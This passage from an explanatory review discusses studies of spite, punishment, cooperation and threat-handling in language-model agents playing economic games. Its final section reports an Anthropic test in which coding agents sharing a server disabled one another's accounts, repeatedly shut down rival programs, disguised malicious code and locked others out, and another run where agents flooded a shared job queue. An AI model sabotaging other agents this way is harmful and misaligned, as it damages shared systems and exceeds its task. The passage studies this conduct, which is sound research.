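The model chooses three times. It first sees only the payoff table. The researchers then tell it that it is ahead or behind by a small or large margin, and it may change its choice. Finally, they tell it which option the other model supposedly chose, and it may change its choice again. The other model never plays. The researchers ran 896 such conversations for each payoff table.

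A selfish agent would choose A. Choosing B instead lowers the agent's own score by 1 point and the other model's by 5, so an agent prefers B if the weight w it places on the other's payoff is below −1/5. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 chose B every time, and Mistral Small did so reliably. This choice is spiteful in its effects, but an agent that only dislikes being behind would also make it, and presenting the game as a 100-point evaluation encouraged comparison. Ramamoorthy and colleagues call Mistral Small cooperative but suspect that Claude and DeepSeek hid a competitive aim behind ethical language. Since all three models made the same choice, these labels must depend partly on how the models explained themselves.

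Their clearest case of spite is a conversation in which Qwen-3 switched from A to C after an aggressive move by its opponent. The switch lowered its own score by 4 points and its opponent's by 8. B would have given Qwen-3 the same lead and left it with 3 more points than C. An agent with w below −1 would have gone further and chosen D. C is among the best options only when w = −1, because B, C and D are then worth the same. Qwen-3 may have been retaliating, or it may have miscalculated its lead.

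Llama 4 Maverick was the most destructive model. In a second table, the four options gave the model and its opponent 5 and 7, 4 and 1, 2 and −2, or −1 and −6 points. Llama moved from moderate choices to ones that hurt its opponent heavily, even when it lost points itself. This table is a better test of spite because each successive option lowers the model's own score and raises its lead over its opponent. The last option is best for any agent with w below −3/4.

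Ramamoorthy and colleagues report average scores for how far each model pushed its opponent down, but not the share of games in which it gave up points to do so. These scores therefore aren't comparable with the rate of spite that Watson and colleagues found in people. Ramamoorthy and colleagues also gave the models questionnaires about envy, but warn that a model may claim emotions it doesn't have. In its answers, Gemini 2.0 Flash described being surpassed as infuriating, but in the game it mostly adjusted its choices to balance its own points against its lead.

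### Punishment with and without reasoning

*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) compared ordinary models with reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. In two games, a model could give up 6 points to remove 30 from a wrongdoer. In one, the model had given its partner 50 points, which the game doubled, and the partner had given nothing back. In the other, a player had taken 30 points from a third player, who lost 50. The table shows how often each model punished in 100 trials.

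| Model | Punished its own partner | Punished on another's behalf |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13 | 98 |
| o1 (reasoning) | 4 | 59 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 100 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (reasoning) | 74 | 81 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 90 | 95 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 79 | 100 |

They also tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet. With its reasoning mode on, the model punished its own partner less often but punished on another's behalf more often.

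GPT-4o's results don't look like personal revenge, since it rarely punished the partner who had let it down. But the offences differed, because the partner only failed to give, while the player in the other game took points from someone. All the prompts said that future interaction was uncertain, so a model might have punished to deter. Neither game let a model hurt someone who had done nothing wrong, so the results can't show whether models have a general wish to harm others.

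Reasoning also made models less generous. GPT-4o cooperated in 95 of 100 prisoner's dilemmas and o1 in 16, so o1 was closer to a selfish agent, which would neither cooperate nor punish in a single round. This selfishness lowered the group's earnings. In a ten-round public goods game with no option to punish, groups of four GPT-4o models earned 3,932 points on average, while groups of four o1 models earned 740.

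Answers to prompts are weak evidence of a lasting preference. DeepSeek-V3, for example, cooperated in only 3 of 100 prisoner's dilemmas but punished an uncooperative partner in 90 of 100 trials, which looks like spite. Yet when it could divide 100 points as it liked, it gave away about 49, so the dictator test described earlier would class it as fair. Repeating one prompt 100 times shows how consistently a model responds to that wording, but a preference should also persist when the wording, the game or how much the model loses by doing harm changes.

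*When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) tested models in repeated prisoner's dilemmas and public goods games with an explicit moral context. It reports that the models often failed to act in line with that context, particularly when the moral choice meant a personal loss.

### Fine-tuning with a penalty for betrayal

Fine-tuning changes the model itself by continuing its training on a narrower task. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, applied rewards like those from their earlier matrix-game experiments to Gemma2-2b-it, a small open model with about 2 billion parameters. It played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with these payoffs:

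| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Defect** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

The prompt called the actions "action1" and "action2", showed the payoff table and both players' last moves, and asked for the choice that would earn the most points. The researchers trained separate copies of the model on four rewards:

- the game payoff alone
- the sum of both players' payoffs
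- the deontological reward from those experiments, with a penalty of 3 instead of 5
- the game payoff combined with the same penalty

The last of these is an act penalty added to the original reward:

Rᵢ′ = Rᵢ − 3 if the agent defects after its opponent cooperated

Rᵢ′ = Rᵢ otherwise

In all four versions, the model received −6 instead of the usual reward whenever it answered with anything other than the two action names. The researchers trained the model with proximal policy optimisation, a standard method that limits how far each update can change a policy. In the main experiments, the opponent was either tit for tat or a second copy of the model learning at the same time. They also trained the model against opponents that always cooperated, always defected or acted at random.

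The model trained on game payoffs learned to defect against tit for tat, although lasting cooperation would have earned it 3 points per round instead of 1. Training probably rewarded each answer only with that round's payoff. If so, defecting earns 1 point more than cooperating whatever the opponent does, and a penalty above 1 is enough to deter it.

With the game payoff and the penalty together, the model learned not to betray a cooperator, but it still defected about half the time overall. Under this reward, defecting after the opponent has cooperated loses 2, while defecting after the opponent has defected still gains 1, so the model should copy its opponent's last move. Two players that copy each other repeat the pattern they start with, and the researchers started each episode from a random history, which explains the frequent defection. The penalty let the model retaliate, which preserves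 deterrence, but gave it no reason to return to cooperation after a defection.

The model trained only on the penalty almost never defected against a cooperator, and during training it shifted toward cooperation in general. The model trained on the sum of payoffs learned to cooperate with a tit-for-tat opponent. When two copies learned together, the results were similar, with slightly more defection under the summed payoff and the combined reward.

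The researchers also trained some models on game payoffs for 500 episodes and then on a moral reward for another 500. These models partly unlearned their selfish play during training, and in later tests they played much like models that had received only the moral reward.

Like the earlier experiments, this one measures resistance to temptation, not spite. The penalty of 3 would also have been too small to stop a spiteful model, because a relative-payoff agent gains 4 from each defection in this game.

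### Whether the training transfers

Tennant and colleagues tested the trained models in four other games, with the actions renamed "action3" and "action4" and an opponent that acted at random. The model trained only on the penalty almost never defected against a cooperator in any of them. The model trained on the sum of payoffs cooperated nearly all the time, even where this hurt both players. In one game, mutual defection gives each player 4, mutual cooperation gives each 1, and a mismatch gives nothing. Against a random opponent, cooperating earns each player 0.5 on average and defecting earns each of them 2. The model had learned to cooperate and kept doing so, even though defecting would have increased the sum it was trained on.

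Other tests suggest that the models had partly learned labels and positions. When the researchers swapped the meanings of "action1" and "action2", the selfish model appeared moral and the moral ones appeared worse, since each tended to keep choosing its usual label. When they reversed both the rows and the columns of the payoff table, the selfish model picked cooperation as often as it had picked defection before. Good results with "action3" and "action4" in the original order may therefore depend partly on that order. *MoralReason* (2025) similarly argues that the training and test games are too alike to show that the model generalises. Its own method applies reinforcement learning to the model's moral reasoning as well as its final choices.

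A designer can also fine-tune a model without any reward during training. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) uses one formula for what a selfish agent values and another for a morally motivated agent. It calculates each agent's best choices in a prisoner's dilemma where players move in turn, then trains GPT-4o to reproduce them. In principle, a formula with a negative w would produce examples of spite just as easily, and researchers could test penalties on models trained on those examples.

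### Redirecting threats

Penalties and weights are meant to stop agents from doing harm, while a surrogate goal reduces the damage when a threat fails and is carried out. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, give the example of a rival who threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking someone's business unless the owner leaves the market. The owner tells their AI agent to treat the rival burning $100 as just as bad as the rival spending it on the advertisements. The rival can now threaten to burn the money instead, and this threat should be as likely to succeed. If the agent refuses and the rival burns the money, the business suffers no damage.

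In the harm game, if an opponent destroyed 1 of its own points, the agent would respond as if the opponent had destroyed 3 of the agent's points. A failed threat would then destroy 1 point in total instead of 4. This amounts to a reward penalty for an outcome that doesn't hurt the agent's owner.

The method is meant for threats used as bargaining tools, and it gives little protection against spite. A selfish opponent loses 1 point whether it attacks or burns a point, so both threats are equally believable. A relative-payoff opponent would gain 2 from attacking and lose 1 from burning, so it would rather attack. Even a selfish opponent has no reason to switch to threatening to burn a point, because both threats work equally well. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest making the agent slightly less willing to give in to the original threat, but this could backfire if the opponent doesn't know about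 the surrogate goal. The opponent must also believe that the agent holds that goal.

The researchers tried four ways of giving a language model such a goal:

- a prompt that explains the goal
- fine-tuning on example responses
- a three-step procedure that detects a surrogate threat, rewrites it as the ordinary threat, and asks the model to respond to the rewritten version in a fresh conversation
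- the same procedure with a model fine-tuned for the rewriting

The study used 101 scenarios, written with GPT-4's help, to compare how often a model gave in to each kind of threat, with 20 responses per scenario. GPT-3.5 was fine-tuned on example answers, not with reinforcement learning.

Fine-tuning made the responses to the two threats most similar. The three-step procedure was nearly as effective, and the simple prompt was much less so. The three-step procedure had the fewest side effects. In 1,216 other scenarios, where the model could prevent money from burning but nobody had made a threat, the procedure changed the model's choices by roughly 1 to 5 percentage points, depending on the model, compared with about 9 for fine-tuning. The procedure worked less well with GPT-3.5 because the model often refused to rewrite the threats and produced usable responses in only 55 of the 101 scenarios.

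In early trials, some models never gave in to threats, while others gave in to pointless threats about as often as to real ones, so the researchers had to add instructions against this. The scenarios allowed models only to give in or refuse, and the threats were fixed text. The experiment therefore shows that a model can treat two threats alike, but not that a real opponent would choose the harmless one.

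### Coding agents with incompatible tasks

The most dramatic example of hostility between language-model agents comes from a test that did not reward harm. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes the test in *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (13 August 2026). Three copies of one model had access to the same server, and each had to rewrite a program there in a different language. None knew at first about the others. Anthropic based the test on behaviour it had seen in real use. The test lasted up to four hours, and Anthropic ran it 120 times per model.

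All the models tested soon assumed that the other agents were obstructing them on purpose, and began to sabotage those agents. Agents disabled one another's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down rival programs, and disguised malicious code as another agent's work. Some runs ended when one agent locked the rest out, and others when all but one gave up. In many runs, the agents worked out that they had conflicting instructions, apologised, removed their malicious code and asked for a human to decide. Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of runs, while most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled.

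This looks much more like conflict over a task than spite. Only one version of the program could stay in place, so shutting down a rival's version helped an agent finish its own job, just as removing a competitor helped agents collect apples in Gathering. The truces are also evidence against a wish to harm, since the agents undid damage once they understood the conflict. The mistaken belief that the others were hostile may have made the fighting worse, and an endless fight could be self-destructive for the group by leaving the server unusable for everyone. To test for a spiteful preference, a tester could let one agent finish and secure its work, then see whether it kept attacking even when doing so hurt its progress on a new task.

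Agents can ruin a shared resource without hostility. In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents managed queues of jobs on a system with limited capacity and no other way to coordinate. They all sent requests so often that one run produced 2.4 million requests and only 117 accepted jobs. Rewarding agents partly for other agents' success might discourage such flooding, but penalizing attacks would not, because no agent attacked another.

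A penalty for sabotage would be hard to specify even on the shared server, because shutting down a program or removing an account is often legitimate maintenance, and the agents disguised some of their attacks. A penalty based only on how a run ended would also miss attacks that were later reversed. In some runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent locked the others out, then restored their access and agreed to a truce.
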